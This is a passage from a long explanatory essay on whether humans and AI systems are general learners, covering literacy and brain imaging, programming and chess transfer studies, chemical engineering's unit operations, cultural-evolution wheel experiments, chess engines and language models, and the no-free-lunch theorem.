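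In 2010, Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of adults who could read and adults who could not, to see what literacy changes. In the readers, the word area responded to print, early visual areas responded more strongly, and written sentences could activate the whole language network on the left side of the brain. Even an area that processes speech sounds responded more strongly. But the word area responded less to faces and checkerboards than it did in people who could not read, and the team speculated that learning to read might make people worse at perceiving faces.

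Later work does not settle whether they were right. *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces* cites evidence that the area's response to faces falls as young children learn more letters. However, its own experiments found a stronger inversion effect in literate adults, meaning that turning a face upside down disrupted their perception of it more. Psychologists usually take this as a sign that someone perceives an upright face as a whole, so the result does not look like a loss of skill with faces. *The emergence of the visual word form* used repeated scans of children learning to read, and found that the areas for faces, places and other categories were largely in place by age five or six and changed very little over almost two years. So literacy probably does reduce one area's response to faces, but there is little sign that it makes readers worse at recognising people.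 *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) notes that how reading changes the visual system is a long-standing debate.

Practice is one likely reason why reading has its own brain area when programming apparently does not. Most readers start as small children and see thousands of words a day for the rest of their lives. Ivanova and colleagues' Python participants had started programming at 16, on average, and had done it for about six years. A specialised area for code might appear only after much longer, or it might be too small for a scanner to detect. Ivanova and colleagues also suggest that people need the network for new problems throughout life, which may keep any part of it from specialising permanently in one subject. Liu and colleagues studied more experienced programmers and still found no relation between years of programming and the overlap of code with language, but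 15 people are too few to rule out a gradual change.

Reading and programming also make different demands. A practised reader meets the same few thousand words again and again, so a brain circuit that recognises them instantly is useful. Programs use few symbols but combine them in new ways, and a programmer usually has to work out what each combination does. That seems closer to problem-solving than to recognition, so a fixed circuit might help with it much less.

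### What overlapping activity leaves open

Two skills can activate the same brain area without using it in the same way. Liu and colleagues' scanner measured activity in blocks of about 17 cubic millimetres, each large enough to hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. Logic and code could use separate groups of neurons within a block, and the scanner would still show a complete overlap. Liu and colleagues accept that the two might be separate at a finer scale.

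Activity in a brain area also does not show that a person needs that area to perform a task. Damage is better evidence of that. Injuries to parts of the left parietal cortex can impair the ability to handle numbers, even though those parts do not respond selectively to numbers in scans. Programmers could similarly need areas that look unremarkable in scans. Neither of the 2020 studies tested patients with brain damage.

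The programs were also very short, with at most a loop or a condition and none of the large structures that professional programmers manage. Participants only had to read them, and writing code may depend on other brain areas. *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use* describes a 2020 experiment in which writing code used areas on the right side of the brain involved in planning and spatial ability, and the brain activity looked quite different from that during prose writing.

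A brain network that helps with every kind of task may still handle some much less well than others. Liu and colleagues' programmers answered 98 per cent of the language questions correctly, 94 per cent of the mathematics questions and only 82 per cent of the logic questions, although programmers are presumably better than most people at logic. The questions were not equally difficult, so these scores only illustrate the point, but they fit Pinker's view that people can learn abstract subjects, with difficulty, by reusing old faculties. A general learner has an inductive bias too, and in people it seems to favour cups over mirror-image letters and sentences over symbolic logic.

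### Does learning to program improve other skills?

If programming exercises a network that people use for many hard tasks, a programming course might make them better at those tasks too. Researchers can test this with educational experiments, but not with brain scans. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) combined 105 studies with 9,139 participants, mainly schoolchildren. Every study compared students who learned to program with a control group who did not. The courses lasted 25 hours on average.

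Scherer and colleagues express the results as *g*, roughly the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups (the standard deviation). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.47 means that the average student who learned to program did better than about 68 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if *g* were zero.

The effect on tests of programming itself, called near transfer, was 0.75. This mostly shows that students learn programming in programming courses, and it comes from only 13 studies. The effect was 0.29 in studies that assigned students to groups at random and 0.95 in the rest, so some of the apparent effect may come from differences between the students before they started.

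Far transfer, the effect on other skills, was 0.47 across 102 studies. That is a large benefit for 25 hours of teaching, but it depends heavily on what the control group was doing. Some control groups had their normal lessons, while others took a different course designed to train the skill in question, such as another way of teaching reasoning in one experiment. Far transfer was 0.64 against groups without such a course and 0.15 against groups with one. An effect of 0.15 puts the average programming student above only about 56 per cent of the control group.

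This drop has two possible explanations. Programming may improve reasoning, but other courses may do so about as well, which would leave only a small difference between them. Or much of the larger figure may come from the excitement of a new course and extra attention from teachers, which students in normal lessons did not get. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but either way, a school has little reason to choose programming over direct training in the skill it wants pupils to have. About 70 per cent of the results in the whole analysis came from comparisons without an alternative course, so the average of 0.47 is closer to the larger figure. Far transfer was also larger in published studies (0.58) than in theses, conference papers and other less formal reports (0.43).

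| Skill tested | Effect of learning to program (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Creative thinking | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | 0.44 |
| Reasoning | 0.37 |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 |
| Achievement in other school subjects | 0.28 |
| Reading and writing | −0.02 |

The order in the table is uncertain, because many of the differences are too small to be reliable. The figure for creative thinking falls to 0.52 without a few extreme results. The lack of any effect on reading and writing is clearer, although few studies measured it.

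If programming strengthened the multiple-demand network as exercise strengthens a muscle, tests of reasoning should be among the first to show it. They did improve, but by less than mathematics did, and the gain in mathematics has a simpler explanation. Several studies used Logo, a language in which children write programs that draw geometric shapes, and then tested them on geometry. Those children had been learning geometry all along. In 1901, Robert Woodworth and Edward Thorndike proposed that learning transfers to the extent that two tasks have elements in common, and Scherer and colleagues' results fit that idea fairly well. (Studies of chess lessons raise the same problem.)

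Skill in one field may not carry over to another, even when both rely on the same brain network. A programmer who takes up chemical engineering can reason about a reactor with the same network used to read code, but still has to learn almost all the chemistry.

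## How chemical engineering was built and is learned

Factories made acid, soap, sugar and dyes on a large scale before anyone worked as a chemical engineer. Chemists understood the reactions, mechanical engineers understood the pumps and boilers, and each industry had its own practical knowledge of how to combine the two. Most of what someone learned in ten years of making soda would not have helped in a sugar refinery.

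George Davis had seen more kinds of factory than most people through his work as an inspector under the Alkali Act, a British law that limited the acid fumes from soda works. In 1887 he gave twelve lectures on chemical engineering at the Manchester Technical School, and in 1901 he published *A Handbook of Chemical Engineering*. He grouped his material by what factories do to substances, such as moving, evaporating or distilling them, rather than by product. Some critics complained that the lectures contained only everyday know-how. Davis did draw on ordinary British practice, but his arrangement let a soap maker see that a sugar refiner had the same problem.

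The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started a four-year course in chemical engineering in 1888 under the chemist Lewis Norton, and other American universities followed in the 1890s. The early courses mostly combined mechanical engineering with descriptions of one chemical industry after another. In 1915 Arthur D. Little, a consultant who advised MIT, proposed a different basis for the courses. He argued that any chemical process, on any scale, is a series of basic steps, such as grinding, mixing, crystallising and filtering, which he called *unit operations*. There are not very many of them, and any one process uses only a few.

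To see what this saves, suppose that 50 industries each use 8 steps. A course that treats each industry separately has 400 steps to teach. If all the industries draw on the same 20 steps, the course has to teach only those 20, plus whatever is peculiar to each industry. (The numbers are invented.)

Distillation, for example, separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Whisky makers, oil refiners and producers of liquid oxygen all use it, and an engineer can analyse all three plants with the same method. The differences between the plants still matter. A plant that distils air runs at about −190°C and can explode if traces of hydrocarbons build up in the liquid oxygen. But engineers did move between industries. Margaret Hutchinson Rousseau, who designed the first commercial penicillin plant in the 1940s, also worked on synthetic rubber and aviation fuel.

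### The same method for heat and for matter

Unit operations turned out to have parts in common too. Drying, distilling and dissolving all depend on how quickly heat and matter move. In 1960 Robert Bird, Warren Stewart and Edwin Lightfoot published *Transport Phenomena*, a textbook organised around the movement of momentum, heat and matter. The simplest laws for the three have the same form:

| What moves | Law | Equation | Coefficient |
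|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Newton's law of viscosity | τ = −μ (d*u*/d*y*) | Viscosity, μ |
| Heat | Fourier's law | *q* = −*k* (d*T*/d*x*) | Thermal conductivity, *k* |
| Matter | Fick's law | *J* = −*D* (d*c*/d*x*) | Diffusion coefficient, *D* |

The left side of each equation is a flux, the amount that crosses each square metre every second. The right side contains a gradient, which is how steeply the fluid's speed (*u*), the temperature (*T*) or the concentration (*c*) changes with distance. The minus sign means that the flux runs from fast to slow, hot to cold or concentrated to dilute.

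Suppose a tank at 150°C has 5 centimetres of insulation with a conductivity of 0.04 watts per metre per degree, and the outside of the insulation is at 30°C. The temperature drops by 120 degrees over 0.05 metres, a gradient of 2,400 degrees per metre. Multiplying the gradient by the conductivity gives a heat loss of 96 watts per square metre.

Microbes in a fermentation tank need oxygen from air bubbles. Suppose the oxygen has to cross a layer of still water 0.1 millimetres thick around each bubble. The water touching the bubble holds about 0.26 moles of oxygen per cubic metre, and the microbes keep the concentration on the far side close to zero. The gradient is 0.26 divided by 0.0001, or 2,600 moles per cubic metre per metre. Multiplying this by the diffusion coefficient of oxygen in water, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second, gives a flux of 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ moles per square metre per second,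 or about 0.6 grams of oxygen per square metre per hour.

A student who can do the first calculation already has the method for the second, and can also see how to get more oxygen to the microbes. Thinner insulation lets through more heat, so a thinner layer of water should let through more oxygen, and stirring the tank makes the layer thinner. Adolf Fick, a physiologist, used the same analogy in 1855 when he modelled his proposed law on the one Joseph Fourier had published for heat in 1822.

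The analogy extends to how long spreading takes. Heat or matter takes roughly *L*²/*α* to spread a distance *L* through still material, where *α* measures how quickly it spreads. In water, *α* is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ square metres per second for heat, so heat spreads one centimetre in about 12 minutes. For dissolved oxygen, *α* is *D*, and the same distance takes about 14 hours.

The analogy between concentration and temperature fails at the surface of the bubble. Where air touches water, the two have the same temperature but different concentrations of oxygen. Air at room temperature holds about 8.6 moles of oxygen per cubic metre, 33 times as much as water in contact with it can hold. A student who treated concentration like temperature would use 8.6 in the calculation instead of 0.26 and overestimate the flux by a factor of 33.

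Momentum matches less closely because it has a direction. In three dimensions, describing its flux at a point takes nine numbers, while describing the flux of heat takes three. A fluid flowing round a blunt object also pushes on it by pressure, which has no counterpart in the movement of heat or matter. In turbulent flow, the simple laws do not give the total flux, but engineers can often estimate the transfer of matter from measurements of heat transfer, using a formula that Thomas Chilton and Allan Colburn published in 1934. So a chemical engineer has to learn both the form that the laws share and the many cases where it does not hold.

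### What a student needs

Anyone using these laws must already know what a gradient is. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics advises school pupils interested in the field to take chemistry, physics, biology and mathematics, including calculus. University students go on to differential equations and more chemistry and physics. They learn to account for all the matter and energy entering and leaving a process, then study fluid flow, heat transfer, separation, reactors, control and safety, and usually finish by designing a plant.

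According to the Bureau, a bachelor's degree usually takes four years. An American engineer who wants a professional licence typically needs at least four more years of work experience and has to pass two examinations. That makes about eight years of training, after about twelve years of school. An 18-year-old starting the course can fairly be called a "general learner", but has already learned a good deal of what earlier people worked out.

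### Clever individuals or accumulated knowledge

A student applying a method for heat to oxygen is a good example of what Pinker means by metaphorical abstraction, the reuse of old faculties on new subjects. He suggests that this reuse may work through a memory for analogies. For example, someone trying to even out a photograph by darkening one patch after another may remember levelling a wobbly table by sawing a bit off each leg in turn. Pinker thinks that combining such borrowed ideas into larger structures could produce the thinking that modern science requires.

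In Pinker's account, language lets people build on one another's discoveries, and teachers keep the skills they pass on. But he thinks new techniques come mainly from individuals who reason about causes, and he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone what even a small foraging society knows. The Central Inuit of Arctic Canada had to make warm clothes, snow houses, lamps that burned seal fat and harpoons for hunting seals through holes in the ice. They had no good wood for bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn and antler and lashed a web of sinew to the back, the side that stretches when the bow bends. Other peoples glued the sinew on, but the Inuit probably had no glue that worked in the cold and damp.

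John Franklin's well-equipped British expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846. Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, yet all of Franklin's men died of starvation and scurvy. Roald Amundsen and his crew spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived. The contrast shows that intelligence without local knowledge is not enough. But it is a poor test of what people can invent, because Franklin's men were ill and may also have had lead poisoning from their tinned food.

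A better test comes from the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their tools. The group lost its kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears. People remembered the tools but could not make them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and showed them how. The Polar Inuit then adopted the tools at once. They were skilled people in their own country and knew what they were missing, so it is hard to blame their failure on unfamiliar surroundings.

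Boyd and colleagues also argue that copying doesn't necessarily help a species just because it is easier than discovery. Suppose knowing the right behaviour is worth 10 units and working it out takes 3, so a person who works it out gains 7. The first copiers gain almost 10. As copying spreads, however, more people copy from other copiers, and in a changing world more of what they copy is out of date. Copying keeps spreading until copiers also gain only 7 on average, and the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

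Copying helps the whole population only if it also helps people produce better knowledge. It may do so if people work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard, if they improve on what they copied, or if they copy whoever is most successful. Small improvements are easier to find than large ones. A small random change to a decent bow has roughly an even chance of making it better, while a large one will probably ruin it. Someone who inherits a decent bow can therefore get further than someone who starts from nothing.

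Accidents can help too. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to keep his kayak steady enough to shoot from, so he fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. It worked badly, but younger hunters copied it. Embarrassed by their crude rudders, they hid them below the waterline, where they worked much better. Reimer had reasoned about the problem, and his imitators improved his solution without meaning to, so the story gives some support to each side.

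People who use a technique should generally know why it works if techniques are worked out by reasoning about causes and the understanding is passed on, but many will not know if techniques accumulate by copying. Women in some Fijian communities avoid certain fish during pregnancy. These taboos reduce their risk of poisoning, but the women explain them in quite different ways. *Cultural evolution* (2021) describes a study of hunters among the Hadza, a foraging people, whose results suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. This conclusion is modest because few professional engineers have complete causal understanding of anything they design.

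### The wheel experiment

Boyd, Maxime Derex and two other colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory experiment published in 2019. Students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible settings. Only two properties affected the speed. A wheel with its weights near the hub is easier to spin, and a wheel whose centre of mass starts high and towards the slope gets a better initial push.

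The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and every student after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced. The students then took a test in which they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

Average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person in the chain to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible 154 or so. Test scores barely changed, at 4.60 out of ten for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 3.3. The wheels improved, apparently without the students understanding them any better. But with so few chains, the estimate of the change in scores is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a gain of up to a quarter of a point per person, or one point over the whole chain.

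In another 14 chains, each participant also wrote a short theory for the next. This didn't make the wheels noticeably faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties, while 32 received one about a single property and 18 something irrelevant. People who inherited a theory about one property understood that property better and the other worse. They mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they had little chance to see what it left out.

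François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed, as they explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. One of its three answer options, "no difference", was never correct, so students who assumed that each option would be right about equally often could have got a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests of 24 questions without that option, and found that understanding did rise along with speed. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues later argued in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* that people's understanding of how things work steers their changes towards similar solutions.

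In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, a third team (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people. They dropped the "no difference" answer but kept the original ten pairs of wheels, and test scores rose only slightly, so that option is unlikely to fully explain the difference between Lille and Lyon. Participants' written theories did improve, by about 0.4 points per person on a four-point scale over the first four people in each chain. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but test scores were not associated with either theory quality or wheel speed.

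Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. This is plausible, but each person had also read the previous person's theory, so the later theories may be better partly because their writers copied and corrected what they had read. In that case, understanding was also accumulating down the chain, as it does in successive editions of a textbook.

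Participants in all of these experiments could reason, so the experiments couldn't show how much reasoning contributed. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex found a way to take reasoning out in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*. Some of their participants adjusted the weights on a digital wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders that followed the same hidden rules, without being told about a wheel. For a third group, the computer assigned a fixed random payoff to every setting of the sliders, so there was no pattern to discover and people could only try settings and keep the ones with high payoffs.

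Payoffs rose along the chains in all three groups, so copying and luck were enough for some improvement. People earned roughly 11 pence more per attempt when there was a pattern to find, but part of this gain was accidental. First-time players tended to put all four sliders at the same distance, and on the wheel these balanced settings happened to pay 22.6 pence on average, against 8.44 for the rest. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which balanced settings had no such advantage. The benefit of a pattern fell to about 4 pence, and it came mostly from the first three people in each chain. The two experiments together had 900 participants.

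People who knew they were dealing with a wheel did not do measurably better than people who saw only sliders, although they explored differently, which suggests that they were using some intuition about physics. For this task, at least, a general ability to notice which changes improve the result was as useful as knowledge of how wheels move. But a chemical plant is far more complex than four sliders, and exploring at random there could be fatal within the first few attempts.

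The anthropologist Olivier Morin makes a related objection in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. He argues that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random". The students in Lille, for instance, avoided settings that would obviously have slowed the wheel. Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part, although Boyd still thinks the evidence favours the cultural niche on balance. Saral and colleagues' results fit a compromise in which copying alone can improve a technique, but reasoning gets people to a good one sooner.

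### What a general learner has to inherit

Chemical engineers rely both on principles that explain what happens and on results they look up. An engineer can use Fourier's law to explain why thicker insulation reduces heat loss. To estimate how fast heat passes from a pipe to turbulent water inside it, the same engineer may use a standard formula containing the number 0.023. Earlier researchers got that number by fitting measurements, and most people who use it could not derive it. They know roughly when the formula applies and look it up.

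People had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before 1888, but none could have become a competent chemical engineer in four years of study. They lacked calculus, chemistry, measured coefficients and, for most of that time, writing. Much of the practical knowledge in Davis's handbook already existed in the factories he inspected, but a newcomer had to learn it one industry at a time. Specialising took less time and effort once other people had collected the knowledge, tested it and arranged it so that one lesson applied to many industries.

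So the human route takes more than the four years of a degree, as the LessWrong poster pointed out. It also takes the earlier work of building up the knowledge, but many students can share the results because a textbook is as useful to the second reader as to the first. Teaching also seems to help knowledge build up. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that improvements accumulate more readily in experiments where people can use teaching or language. Inherited knowledge is useless without a capable learner, and a chimpanzee with Davis's handbook could not distil anything.

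The AI researcher Paul Christiano has used a related point to argue against expecting a sudden jump in AI abilities like the one that seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Chimpanzee evolution, he argued, was not mainly selecting for the ability to develop technology, so their poor results are weak evidence of what a slightly better brain could do if it were selected for that ability. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made the argument more specific in 2021. Chimpanzees had no accumulating culture, so a talent for adding to one would have helped them little. But AI developers train their systems on human language from the start, so later systems should not get a large, sudden gain from discovering culture.

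Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI, replied that small improvements in other abilities might still produce large gains in performance. A system that gets each step of an argument right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is 90 per cent. An AI system could therefore learn all of chemical engineering from its training data and still improve abruptly at using it.

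## Chess players and chess programs

Learners are easier to compare in chess than in chemical engineering, because people, purpose-built programs and general AI models all play by the same rules and earn ratings from their results. The game is about 1,500 years old, or 60 generations, so evolution has had too little time to build a specialist for it either.

### What a chess master learns

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon published an experiment with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a chess position for five seconds and tried to rebuild it from memory. When the positions were from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no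 better than the beginner.

Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, such as a castled king behind three pawns, rather than simply having better memories. Someone who can keep only a few things in mind will remember more pieces if each thing is a group of four or five. The players' timing supported this idea, because they put down several related pieces quickly and then paused before the next group. Simon and another colleague estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Chase and Simon thought that recognising a chunk also brings suitable moves to mind, so the master has fewer moves to consider.

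Three players is a small sample, but other researchers have repeated the result many times. In 1996 Simon and Fernand Gobet pooled 13 such studies and found that stronger players do remember random positions slightly better. This still fits the theory, because a few familiar groups of pieces appear by chance and a master knows more of these groups.

Learning these patterns takes years. Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) asked 104 players in Argentina how much they had practised. Those who became masters needed about 11,000 hours on average, but the fastest needed 3,016 and the slowest 23,608. Some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. The players estimated their hours from memory, but poor memory is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. People seem to differ greatly in how much they gain from an hour of practice.

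Chess lessons probably do little for other skills. Giovanni Sala and Gobet (2016) combined 24 studies of 5,221 young people and found an average effect of 0.34, on the scale used above for programming lessons. That puts the average chess pupil above about 63 per cent of the control group. The effect was 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading. But few of the control groups had an alternative activity, which is also a weakness of the programming studies. In a 2017 analysis, Sala and Gobet found that better-designed studies showed smaller benefits, and concluded that far transfer rarely occurs. In a trial in 100 English primary schools, pupils who had received 30 hours of chess lessons did no better in mathematics a year later than pupils whose schools had carried on as usual.

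A master's 11,000 hours therefore produce skill at chess and not much else, so any generality lies in the capacity to learn.

### Deep Blue, AlphaZero and language models

IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Its special chips examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that engineers had written and tuned by hand. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) remarks that researchers learned from the project how to build a chess program but almost nothing about human thought. Neither the program nor the knowledge behind it was useful for much beyond similar board games.

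AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone. Its neural network takes in a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network towards the moves the search rated highest and the results of the games. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

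DeepMind used this method to train AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each game. The method was general, at least for board games with known rules, but it produced a specialist for each one. The chess network passed Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after about four hours, and finished training after nine hours and 44 million games against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. A person who played one game an hour for 11,000 hours would play one four-thousandth as many games as the chess network did in training.

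General language models can play several games without separate training for each. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) pitted models available in February 2026 against one another in chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of deception. Each pair played 40 games of chess. A model received the position and the moves so far as text, but no list of legal moves, and it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts.

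Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest at chess, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average. The weakest models consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. Where there were many retries, only about 10 to 20 per cent came in the first half of the game, probably because the models had memorised common openings. A typical error was a move that left the model's own king in check. Beginners also make this mistake, but a conventional chess program cannot, because its code generates only legal moves.

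A general model can be much better at one game than at another, even when both seem to require strategy. Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead of GPT-5.2 at chess, but it lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most.

These matches show which language models are better than others, but not how they compare with dedicated chess programs, called engines. To make that comparison, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had each of three recent language models play 32 games against eight engines. They limited the engines to between 1 and 10,000 positions per move and estimated the ratings of both the models and the engines on the scale used by the chess website Lichess.

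| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | 2987 |
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 |

The rating for Leela, an engine that uses a neural network, comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), a news article about the paper. On this kind of scale, a player rated 400 above an opponent should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. Gemini-3.1-Pro should therefore score two or three points in 100 games against Stockfish when Stockfish examines 3,000 positions per move. To judge individual moves, Bhaskar and colleagues let Stockfish examine a million positions, which takes an ordinary computer about a second.

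The ratings are rough because 32 games are few, but a single game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost over $15, so playing more would have been expensive. Still, language models have clearly improved since the tests in *LLM CHESS* (2025), where only one model, o3, played better than the average Chess.com user, who has a rating of 611. The exact gain is uncertain because Chess.com and Lichess use different scales.

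Bhaskar and colleagues' system, QUEEN, combines the two approaches. It connects the Leela network to a small language model, which learns to read the network's internal signals and explain its moves in words. QUEEN has roughly a thousandth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the three leading language models and beats them all, but it plays worse than the Leela network inside it.

An early version of QUEEN, rated 1782, lost every game when the researchers removed its specialist engine network. Novaknown emphasises that the language model is hopeless without the network, citing the resulting rating of 514. The comparison is a little unfair, because 514 comes from the early version and is the rating the researchers give any system that loses all its games. The early version also lost every game when it kept the network but skipped the training that taught the language model to read it,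 so it needed both the network and the training.

### Are people general learners?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people's sense of being general is an illusion, and cited computers' superiority at chess as evidence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying of chess, "We suck." He said people search too slowly and have too little memory to explore enough of the possible moves.

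Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a system with the brain's design could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people invented chess at all, and that Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest player in history, can play so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

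The appeal to unlimited time and memory doesn't help much. A cheap laptop with enough of both could run any program, but someone would still have to write it. The relevant question is what a learner can master with the resources it has, and the example of Carlsen is better evidence of that.

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a stronger argument that LeCun had made years earlier. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random but fixed order, the brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is sure that even an infant could never learn to see as well. The visual system is built on the assumption that neighbouring fibres carry signals from neighbouring points, which would be false under the new wiring. Nobody has done the experiment, but it clearly illustrates a strong inductive bias.

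In February 2026 LeCun and three colleagues published a longer version of his case. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue as follows:

1. People are good at what mattered for survival, such as walking, and poor at much else. They can learn new skills, but only within limits. Carlsen is the best that human learning has achieved in chess, and ordinary programs easily beat him.
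2. People are still extremely useful, so an AI system can be useful without being general.
3. A goal for AI research should be achievable, consistent and measurable. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) fail on at least one count. No finite system can do every computable task well, a definition based on human abilities isn't really general, and a definition based on performing many tasks requires an endless series of tests.
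4. A system that concentrates its limited resources on one task will usually beat a system that spreads them over many. Species and companies face the same trade-off, and training a model on one task can make it worse at another.
5. Researchers should therefore aim for systems that can learn to surpass people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. The measure of progress should be how fast a system learns a new task.

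They call this goal *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain could compute anything in theory, its finite memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The argument for concentrating resources is strongest when tasks have nothing in common. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that if a system divided a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each would receive almost none. This assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with the others, but a chemical engineering student who learns how heat spreads has already learned much of how oxygen spreads. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share an underlying structure, and how often it does is an empirical question.

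Their proposal is also closer to the general route than their title suggests. They want systems to learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data and then adapt quickly to particular tasks. They would rather combine specialists than expect a single system to be the best at everything. But their disagreement with Hassabis about people is largely about a word, since both sides agree that people can learn a great many things and that there are far more they can't.

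### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun's side also relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search and optimisation in 1997. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning, which implies that all learners do equally well on new cases if we average over every possible problem, weighting each equally.

Suppose there are three items, A, B and C, each labelled yes or no, so there are eight possible labellings. Two learners see the labels of A and B and have to guess the label of C. One always guesses that C has the same label as B, and the other always guesses the opposite.

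| A | B | C | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner predicts C correctly in four of the eight possible labellings. No rule could do better, because for any labels of A and B, C is yes in one of the two remaining labellings and no in the other.

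Now suppose the items are temperatures of 60, 80 and 100°C, and the label is whether a certain liquid has reached its boiling point. A liquid that has reached it at one temperature has also reached it at every higher one, so only four of the eight labellings are possible: no-no-no, no-no-yes, no-yes-yes and yes-yes-yes. If these four are equally likely, "same as B" is right three times out of four and "opposite of B" only once. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the problems the learner faces.

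The real world rules out far more than this. A hundred items have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible labellings, and almost none of them has a pattern that anyone could use to predict the next label. Descriptions of up to 40 bits could specify at most about 2 trillion of these labellings, which is fewer than two in every billion billion. A learner that does well only on labellings with short descriptions does not do well on nearly all possible problems, but it may lose very little in practice.

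Chollet makes the same distinction. The theorem gives every conceivable problem equal weight, while the physical laws of our universe produce a much narrower selection. Yampolskiy cites work by Max Tegmark and others on why neural networks do well on these problems. Physical systems tend to have symmetries, and their parts mostly affect their neighbours, so fairly simple functions often describe them. Yampolskiy also suggests that an AI system could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but a rule for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem still applies.

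The theorem shows that every successful learner needs assumptions that suit its problems. Chess engines and people both have such assumptions. But the theorem does not show how many useful domains one set of assumptions can cover, so it cannot settle whether a general learner or a collection of specialists is the better choice for an AI developer.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

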